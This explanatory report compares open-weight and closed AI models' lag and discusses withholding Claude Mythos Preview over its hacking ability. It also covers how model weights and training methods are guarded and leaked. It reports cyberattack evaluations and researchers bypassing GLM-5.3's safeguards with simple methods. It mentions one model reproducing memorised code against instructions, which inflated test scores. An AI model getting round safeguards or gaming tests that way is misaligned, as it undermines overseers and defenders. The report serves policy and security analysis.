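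The open models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. A 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other companies, so actual costs may differ. At the per-task prices, an attacker could try V4-Pro about 45 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, which helps if the target doesn't notice the failures.

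AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities or to the future. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and it doesn't claim that open models will match those jumps equally fast. In October 2026, a study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that the best open model on cyber tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The two organisations used different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag had grown since July, but it also gives no sign that the lag had shrunk further.

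### How the choice of test changes the answer

In June 2026, Jamie Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, plotted how far downloadable models lagged behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Dborin, 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*). The lag had been falling since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December. When he repeated the analysis on all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis made available, the average lag stayed just under five months for the whole period. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately. Dborin doubted the forecast in his title, and he was right to, since on 3 December Raschka found K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on the Progress Index.

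The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared results on nine public tests and eight private ones, whose questions outsiders can't obtain. It measured the gap as the time between the first closed model and the first open model crossing each score threshold, with thresholds set every five percentage points for most tests. Open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones.

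The likely explanation is that developers of open models train on material that resembles the public tests, or don't fully remove the test questions from their training data. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected something similar of Kimi K3. He wrote in *Import AI 465* that its brittleness suggested tuning towards the usual benchmarks at the expense of general ability. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, but the forum analysis suggests a similar explanation and drew on tests that several organisations ran.

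Two of the eight private tests come from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that OpenAI has had access to, and two others have been partly exposed through companies' APIs. If this exposure helped closed models, they crossed some thresholds too early, and the measured lag is too long. The analysis also relied on Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which data points to accept, though the human authors checked some of its judgments and overruled others.

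The choice of test can change the measured gap. An earlier analysis, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, reports that DeepSeek-R1, released four months after o1-preview, had not fully caught up with it on WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning problems. The two models were level on the Progress Index.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used a different measure, the task-length scores published by the research organisation METR. A model's score is the time a human needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Mozilla fitted trends to these scores and got a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy, but the figure is close to Epoch AI's.

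| Who measured, and when | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, at release | 64 to 175 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, averaged over five months | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
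| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months |

### When Artificial Analysis changed its index

In April 2026, the best open models scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By July the gap had halved, with Kimi K3 at 57 and Claude Fable 5 at 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In late October, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index with mostly different tests. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the gap between the leader and the strongest open model was 3 points on the previous version and 12 on the new one, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and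 Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.

The 12-point gap understated the closed models' lead over downloadable ones at the time, because Moonshot hadn't yet published K3.1 Pro's weights. The best downloadable models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32. Moonshot released the weights about a week later, which cut the gap to the best downloadable model from 26 points to 12.

ITHome attributes the wider gap largely to secrecy, since 60 per cent of the new index depends on private questions or hidden answers. The weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* add up to the same share. The index gives 25 per cent each to office work, coding, science and general knowledge, spread over nine tests. The four tests that are not private, GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, make up the other 40 per cent.

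But K3.1 Pro trailed most noticeably on two of these four. ITHome reports that it scored 37 per cent on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions, while Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent. The test counts for a tenth of the index, so it accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which counts for 15 per cent, K3.1 Pro scored 34 per cent and the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63 per cent. Opus 5.5 scored no higher than that, so this test accounts for at most 4.4 points. Together, these two tests with public questions account for up to about 7.5 of the 12 points. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent and beat Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

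The private questions may still have hurt open models, and a new public test works much like a private one until developers start training for it. But the change of subject may have mattered as much, because the new index gives a lot of weight to long scientific tasks, at which open models are weak. In notes on the index, Raschka explains that scores from different versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. The 3-point and 12-point figures are both reasonable, but they measure somewhat different abilities.

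### Errors in both directions

Every lag in the table counts from the day the public got access to a closed model or outsiders could test it. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept to themselves. Epoch AI gives the same warning, because leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and a model needs enough public results to get an ECI. For GPT-3, counting from publication leaves out about seven months. If a company finishes a model three months before release and an open model matches it five months after release, the lag is recorded as five months, although the company was ahead for eight.

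Other errors make open models look further behind than they are. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example with better instructions, tools or further training. AISI made no special effort at elicitation and says it probably underestimated the open models slightly. People who have downloaded the weights can do as much elicitation as they like, including training that the developer would never allow.

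The companies that host open models can also introduce errors. People who run private tests often avoid sending their questions to an open model's Chinese developer, and instead use an outside host that promises not to keep the data. *How far behind are open models* notes that such hosts sometimes run a model slightly wrongly, which can be hard to notice. Luck also biases the comparison. The first model to cross a threshold tends to have scored unusually well by chance, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to cross early.

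None of these errors has a reliable estimate. The largest probably comes from companies keeping finished models to themselves, since this can last for months, while AISI describes its own underestimate as slight.

### Whether the gap is closing

AISI's cyber results show a shrinking lag, but Epoch AI's estimate of the average general lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in the 2026 study. The change is small, and the earlier average covered almost three years while the later one covered five months. The forum analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

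Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis think closed models' lead grows and shrinks in cycles. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three periods: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. In each period, a leading company finds a better method and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. The analysts chose separate tests for each period and ran most of them themselves. They found that with each new period, open models took about half as long to match its first closed model.

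The cycles would explain why the gap seemed to close with R1 and then widened again. The halving is weaker evidence, because three periods give only two comparisons, and the choice of where a period begins affects both. The first closed model of a period is also easier to match than the best one available when the open model appears, since the leading companies may have released several better models by then.

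If Mozilla's trends continue, open models will catch up with closed ones in about eleven months, in the summer of 2027. Mozilla estimates that the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is 4.4/5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling for closed models, and open models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075 doublings, a month. Dborin's trend line also predicted a date when the lag would reach zero, but that date has passed and open models are still behind.

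### From a lag to a protected period

An open model's lag at release can be short even if the closed models it overtakes went unmatched for a long time. Suppose a closed model released in January scores 50 and another released in October scores 60. If an open model that scores 55 comes out in November, its lag is one month, because the first closed model to score at least 55 came out in October. But the January model went ten months without a downloadable equivalent, and the October model still has none.

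OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight GLM-5.1 came within a tenth of a point of it on 7 April 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed it on 20 April, more than eight months after its release. K2.6's own lag by the same scores was about five months. The way to estimate how long a particular model would stay ahead is to look at how long similar models took to be overtaken, as the forum analysis does for each threshold. This is harder for recent models, because open ones haven't overtaken them yet.

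The closed models in these studies were also sold commercially, so other developers could distill them, which they can't do with a fully withheld model. A withheld model may also start with an unusually large lead, because companies are most likely to withhold a model that has jumped ahead of the rest. For both reasons, a withheld model could stay ahead for longer than the average lag, though its lead would be shorter if rivals already knew how to make the same jump.

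The delay also depends on which companies keep releasing weights. On 3 December, Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models, compared with 93 days for the Chinese K3.1 Pro. If Chinese companies had withheld their weights, people who rely on downloadable models would have been almost three months further behind.

Some people who can download a model can't run it. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's set-up for K3 uses 64 or more AI chips, and that vLLM, a common program for running models, needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300s. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 40, 23 points below the top score. According to Epoch AI's page, as of August 2025, frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. People who rent chips or use a company that hosts K3 avoid this extra delay, though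 a host can see what they ask.

A model can lag well behind the frontier and still be good enough to do harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the model it had found six to seven months behind on cyber tests, had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Withholding the best closed models could not have prevented those attacks, because GLM-5.3's weights were already public.

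## A withheld model in 2026: Claude Mythos Preview

The lag estimates come from models that anyone could pay to use. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at attacking software. Testers have since run some of the same tests on it and on rival models, which makes it possible to measure what withholding Mythos Preview achieved.

Anthropic (2026) announced the model on 7 April, claiming that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a model as good. The project had about 50 partners by late May, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic later added roughly 150 organisations in more than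 15 countries.

### Secret weights and restricted access

Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of any of its models, so it would have withheld Mythos Preview's weights even if the model had been harmless. The unusual step was refusing to sell access to the public, which stopped people from using Anthropic's copy and rivals from distilling it.

The refusal lasted about two months. Anthropic wrote in its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it was withholding the model because no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, which SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* describes as a "Mythos-tier" model with strict limits on its help with hacking. The American government restricted both Fable and Mythos until additional safeguards were in place.

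Ordinary customers could therefore buy much of what Mythos Preview could do, except the hacking ability that had worried Anthropic. The public did not have that ability until somebody released a model that was about as good at hacking and had no effective limits.

### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI built a simulated network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has probably done much less than half the work.

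Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. According to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April and reached step 22 on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged step 16.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished the attack by May. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so OpenAI must have done most of the work before it knew what Anthropic had. The protected period against OpenAI was a few weeks at most.

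The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic because the April result probably came from an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes that internal version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at hacking, from the much stronger one that Glasswing partners received. gentic.news reports that Mythos Preview later finished 6 of 10 attempts and solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial controls that no earlier model had completed.

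This is the same attack that Kimi K3 completed in one of ten attempts. AISI ran that test in July with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) is the best public record of how a downloadable model performed on it.

| Model | Attempts finished | Average step reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, April test | 3 of 10 | 22 |
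| Mythos Preview, May test | 6 of 10 | not reported |
| Best American models by July | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | none | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 |

With only ten attempts each, the finish counts are weak evidence of a difference between K3 and the April version of Mythos Preview. If the two were equally good and finished four of their twenty attempts between them, a split at least as uneven as three to one would still happen about 58 per cent of the time. The gap between K3's single success and the 6 of 10 in May is harder to attribute to luck, since a split at least that uneven would happen about 6 per cent of the time.

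The average step is more informative. K3's average of 17 is much closer to that of Opus 4.6, which came out in February, than to that of either version of Mythos Preview. When its weights came out on 27 July, 111 days after Mythos Preview was announced, K3 was about five months behind on this test and had not caught up with the withheld model.

None of this is strong evidence about well-defended companies, because The Last Ones has no defenders, doesn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and contains a route its builders put there for the attacker to find.

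AISI has since built harder networks, and closed models have already solved the hardest. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted route. Both of those OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. It also cautions that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, eight months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, newer models had a different and greater ability that was more worth withholding.

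### From finding a flaw to building an exploit

An attacker needs to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner never allowed. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests only the second step. It uses 41 flaws in Chrome and scores a model on how many of 16 stages it reaches with each. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like.

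Kimi K3's 32 per cent was better than GLM-5.2's 24. But while K3 could get part of the way into the browser, in this test it reached the last stage on none of the 41 flaws, and the best models reached it on an average of 20. A model that succeeded 7 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing on all 41 if the tries were independent.

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained it specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, then published them.

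In late September, Anthropic's own researchers compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Chance could easily explain a difference of six. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, using simple methods that failed against safeguarded Claude models.

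Anthropic sells a competing product and had warned for months that this would happen, so its claim alone shouldn't be treated as conclusive. The American government's estimate supports it. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Four months before August is April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

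The evidence for a match is weaker for long attacks. Irregular, an AI security company, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage scenarios, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar test. There seems to be no published result for GLM-5.3 on The Last Ones. Irregular also found that the model reproduced code from memory when told not to, which could inflate its score on any test built from publicly known flaws.

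A downloadable model had probably matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits by about 28 August, 143 days after the announcement, but it may not yet have matched Mythos Preview at running a whole attack.

### Whether small models could already find the same bugs

Some critics thought that withholding Mythos Preview protected nothing. After the announcement, a start-up called AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model. If recognising those flaws were all that Mythos Preview could do, anyone with a decent graphics card would already have had the capability Anthropic was withholding.

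Epoch AI found much clearer evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead at building exploits than at finding flaws. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, and estimated that the model was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use of the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them.

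The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, gave the sceptics their best example. Several AI tools had searched curl's code before Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did better than those tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so a new tool had little left to find.

AISLE's result also doesn't show that a small model could have done the work alone. Recognising a flaw that Anthropic has already pointed out is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, and a model that flags too much wastes reviewers' time. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's real advantage in finding flaws was that it raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it.

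In the early summer open models were strong at finding and weak at building. Semgrep, a company that makes software for checking code, tested models on one common kind of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see what they asked for. It scored each model by F1, which combines the share of a model's reports that were right (P) with the share of real flaws it found (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

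GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the best Claude model that Semgrep tested, and cost about 17 cents for each flaw it found. GPT-5.5 scored 61 per cent when Semgrep's own software directed the search. Semgrep warned that these results came from one run on one dataset. Its co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that Mythos's real strength was turning a hunch into a working exploit, and that no open-weight model came close.

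AISLE's point about finding flaws was reasonable, but it was a poor argument against withholding Mythos Preview because the scarce ability was building exploits. That ability remained scarce among downloadable models until GLM-5.3.

### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had reported more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

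Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical.

Patching went much more slowly. The table counts only flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers.

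| Date and source | Reported | Fixed | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May, serious flaws, Anthropic | 530 | 75 | 86% |
| 22 May, all flaws, Cloud Security Alliance | 1,596 | 97 | 94% |
| About five months in, Anthropic's public ledger | 2,298 | 202 | 91% |
| The same reports, with the fixes on Anthropic's dashboard | 2,298 | 421 | 82% |

The last two rows come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and leave out 247 reports that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Garrity couldn't reconcile the two counts of fixes. By then the project had 26,153 findings, and fewer than one in ten had reached a maintainer. GLM-5.3's weights came out at about the same time, so most of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed when the public got a comparable model.

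These figures probably make things look worse than they were. They leave out flaws in the partners' own software, which the companies could fix without waiting for anyone. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, and many of the open flaws are less serious than Anthropic's totals suggest. Garrity found that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) criticizes Anthropic for releasing too little detail for outsiders to check its claims. That criticism was fair in May, and the ledger has only partly addressed it.

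The interval was also short compared with the industry's timetable for disclosing flaws. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, so it had to report a flaw by 30 May, less than eight weeks after the announcement, for the full 90 days to pass before 28 August.

Patching was limited by how fast people could work. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. At the average pace of the first five months, maintainers would need another 22 months to clear the reported backlog by the dashboard's count, and more than four years by the ledger's. They will probably speed up, but a few more months of secrecy would have let them clear only a fraction of the backlog.

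Companies fixing their own code did better without Mythos Preview. Business customers used Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### How the forecasts did

SC Media reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. OpenAI had one within weeks, and Z.ai published one in less than five months. The forecast was about many companies, so it may still prove right. But one open release was enough to end the protected period, and it came sooner than the forecast suggested.

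Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, was further off on timing but partly right about the reason. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* put the usual delay before an open copy at 6 to 18 months. Lambert added that open models might stay closer in coding, which developers can teach from public data, and guessed that most of the hacking ability came from coding. He also expected the cost of running such a model, perhaps $10,000 a day for a hundred chips, to limit who could use it. That cost turned out to offer little protection. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built an exploit from two publicly known flaws for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

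AISI had found open models four to seven months behind on hacking, and Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend. If open models had stayed that far behind the trend, one would have matched Mythos Preview after 11 to 14 months, but one did so after about five. Z.ai's decision to train for this ability probably explains part of the difference, and the company could see from Anthropic's announcement that the effort would work. The American accusations of distillation, if true, might explain some of the rest.

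In the autumn, Lambert argued that even a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine, because GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and little had changed. A wave of serious disclosures followed, which people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it.

Both the quiet month and the bad one are weak evidence about a leak in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Mozilla and other large partners had been repairing their software for months. The October disclosures also include flaws that defenders found and fixed themselves, and nobody has published a count of the flaws that attackers found first.

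## Protecting weights compared with protecting training methods

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, it also had to guard the methods it had used to train it, since it would want them for the next model. Every leading AI company has both secret weights and secret training methods. People disagree about which to protect first, partly because weights and methods are useful to different thieves and partly because methods are much harder to keep secret.

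### What a thief gains

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, while a stolen training method helps only with models the thief later trains or improves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this second benefit a generative advantage, and think it makes some methods more valuable, in some respects, than any single model.

How much more valuable depends on the thief. Suppose a developer spends B on training each model, and steals a method that makes training k times more efficient. Each model now costs B/k, so over n models the method saves

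n · B · (1 − 1/k)

A stolen weight file spares the same developer one training run, worth about B. A method with k = 1.5 saves a third of B on each model, so it takes three models to save as much as the file. If the developer's budget triples with each new model, two models are enough. Only models trained before the method becomes public count towards n, because after that the developer could have used the method for free. For a group that can't afford to train models, B is zero and the method saves nothing.

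A group with few chips could still sell a stolen training method to someone richer, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. It might also use the method itself if the method improves a finished model, since such methods often cost little to apply. In the s1 experiment, for instance, a thousand worked examples helped to double a model's score on a mathematics exam. Stealing this kind of method becomes more worthwhile for such groups as downloadable models get better.

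Weights are also of some use in developing new models. Their holder can train other models on unlimited, unfiltered outputs and can use a capable model to help design its successor.

### Six properties, applied to a file and an idea

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard a method is to protect: its size, who needs access to it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can observe it. They add transferability and shelf life, which affect how much an adversary would want the method. The same list also applies to weights.

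The transformer is a good method for comparison because it has been so valuable. Google researchers published it in 2017, but suppose Google had tried to keep it secret. The central rule says how the network combines information from different tokens:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, q, k and v, where q and k have length d. The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ is large when token j is relevant to token i, and the larger it is, the more information token i takes from vⱼ.

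**Size.** An engineer could memorise this rule in a few minutes. Writing out Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights by hand, at one a second, would take about 89,000 years. (Brundage makes the same comparison with a trillion weights, though he overestimates the time, which would be about 32,000 years.)

Nearly everyone who writes software to train or run a transformer has to know how it works, but few of them need the weights of the best model. Sella Nevo, who worked on both of RAND's reports about AI secrets, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI labs doesn't require direct access to the full weights, since staff can use a model by sending it requests.

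Weights sit in files and in the memory of the chips that run them, and a company can keep all of these in a few buildings. If Google had kept the transformer secret, the idea would still have been in code, slides, documents and people's heads. The eight researchers who wrote "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) had all left Google by 2023, and they would have taken the idea with them.

**Observability.** A model's answers reveal very little about its individual weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the company's public service for under $20, but that layer is a small part of a model, and OpenAI then changed the service. How much outsiders can learn about methods varies more. They can sometimes infer part of an architecture from a model's answers and response times, and anyone could see the general idea of a reasoning model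 once OpenAI announced o1. But a subtle training trick may leave no sign.

**Transferability.** Developers use the transformer architecture for text, images, sound and protein structures. A weight file works only with its own architecture, although its holder can train it further for other tasks.

A secret's shelf life depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon others find it for themselves. Nearly all language models still use the transformer, nine years after "Attention Is All You Need" introduced it. Google could hardly have kept it secret for that long, because other researchers had been using similar attention mechanisms since 2014. Weights usually have a shorter shelf life. A downloadable model matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits after about five months.

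Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend. A company therefore can't assume that its most important methods will be large and awkward to steal, as its most important weights usually are.

### What the file gives away about the methods

Anyone with a weight file can see how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how many specialised sub-networks it uses, because the weights are stored in tables whose sizes depend on these choices. Someone who stole the first transformer's weights could probably have worked out most of its design.

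The training methods are much harder to recover. DeepSeek trained R1 from the base version of V3, and the two models have the same architecture. Comparing the files would show that the numbers differ, but not that reinforcement learning changed them or which tasks R1 was trained on. Running R1 would reveal more, since it writes out its reasoning and other developers can train on that output.

Because weights reveal some methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company that wants to protect its methods must first protect its models' weights to an appropriate standard, then add further measures. Otherwise, it would protect only the methods that the weights don't reveal.

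### Guarding a file and guarding people

Brundage suggests limiting how fast data can leave the building where a company keeps its weights. K3's 1.56-terabyte weight file would take 144 days to leave over a one-megabit-per-second connection. At that speed, a page of text describing the transformer would take about a fortieth of a second.

A simple limit on the rate of outgoing data works less well for a popular product. If a company sends its customers 100 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, that is 400 gigabytes, so four days of ordinary answers contain as much data as the whole K3 file. Brundage therefore proposes letting through only approved kinds of requests and answers, up to a daily volume, and reviewing anything else. A company that does not sell access to its model can set a far lower limit, which also makes the file easier to guard.

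Weights are easier to protect than methods, but still hard to protect. In 2025 Nevo said nobody had a reliable way to stop outsiders from extracting the weights of an AI system connected to the internet. Brundage accepts that the hardware features many experts are counting on were not yet ready for full-size models.

The main defence for training methods is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that no one person has all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how the data affects a secret training recipe. In a company with no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second of five security levels, she gets a summary through her manager. At the third, the recipe has a codeword, somebody removes the sensitive parts from the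 summary, and a monitoring system logs the transfer. At the fifth, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two people write the summary in a sealed building, a security officer reviews it, and someone carries it over on a storage device.

Dr Chen still gets her answers, but she waits longer for them and finds it harder to ask follow-up questions. Training research consists largely of such questions, so the delays would add up. The strictest levels also affect people's lives outside work, through limits on travel, a ban on remote work on secret methods, and possibly on-site housing. Nevo told AI Frontiers that the strictest protection for weights would affect only the small groups that work directly on the most advanced models.

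Some of these restrictions would drive people away. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers who had to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Brundage thinks requiring security clearances for everyone is not viable because American AI companies depend so heavily on noncitizens.

Of the twenty experts RAND consulted, most of those from the intelligence world considered measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms essential against hostile states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. But the experts broadly agreed that spies and untrustworthy employees were a primary risk.

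### What has already escaped

The best-known leak of weights followed a limited release. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect. By the middle of March, volunteers were running the smallest model on a laptop, and a team at Stanford had turned it into a passable chatbot for less than $600. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to nearly everyone.

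In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an older Mistral model. Someone with legitimate access passed the file on in that case, and probably in LLaMA's. Every recipient could do the same, so a company that shares weights with hundreds of trusted outsiders should probably expect the weights to become public.

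Outsiders have also broken in. Hackers attacked NovelAI, a small American company, in October 2022, and copies of its image-generating model soon circulated online.

The most recent known case involves Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that the company at first said it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. A month later, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), it said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Both 林 and *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) describe the incomplete models as weights.

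The hackers who breached Fireworks may not have been after model weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group. Fireworks linked the breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals use and resell stolen access to language models, sometimes running up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Criminals can make money this way without copying the weights. The incomplete models involved in the breaches belonged to customers, and many were probably adapted from open-weight models, so much of what they contained may already have been public.

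No leading developer of closed models is publicly known to have had a flagship model's weights stolen. This is only mildly reassuring, because Fireworks took a month to establish that the breach had reached customers' models, and Brundage notes that a company might be hacked without the public finding out.

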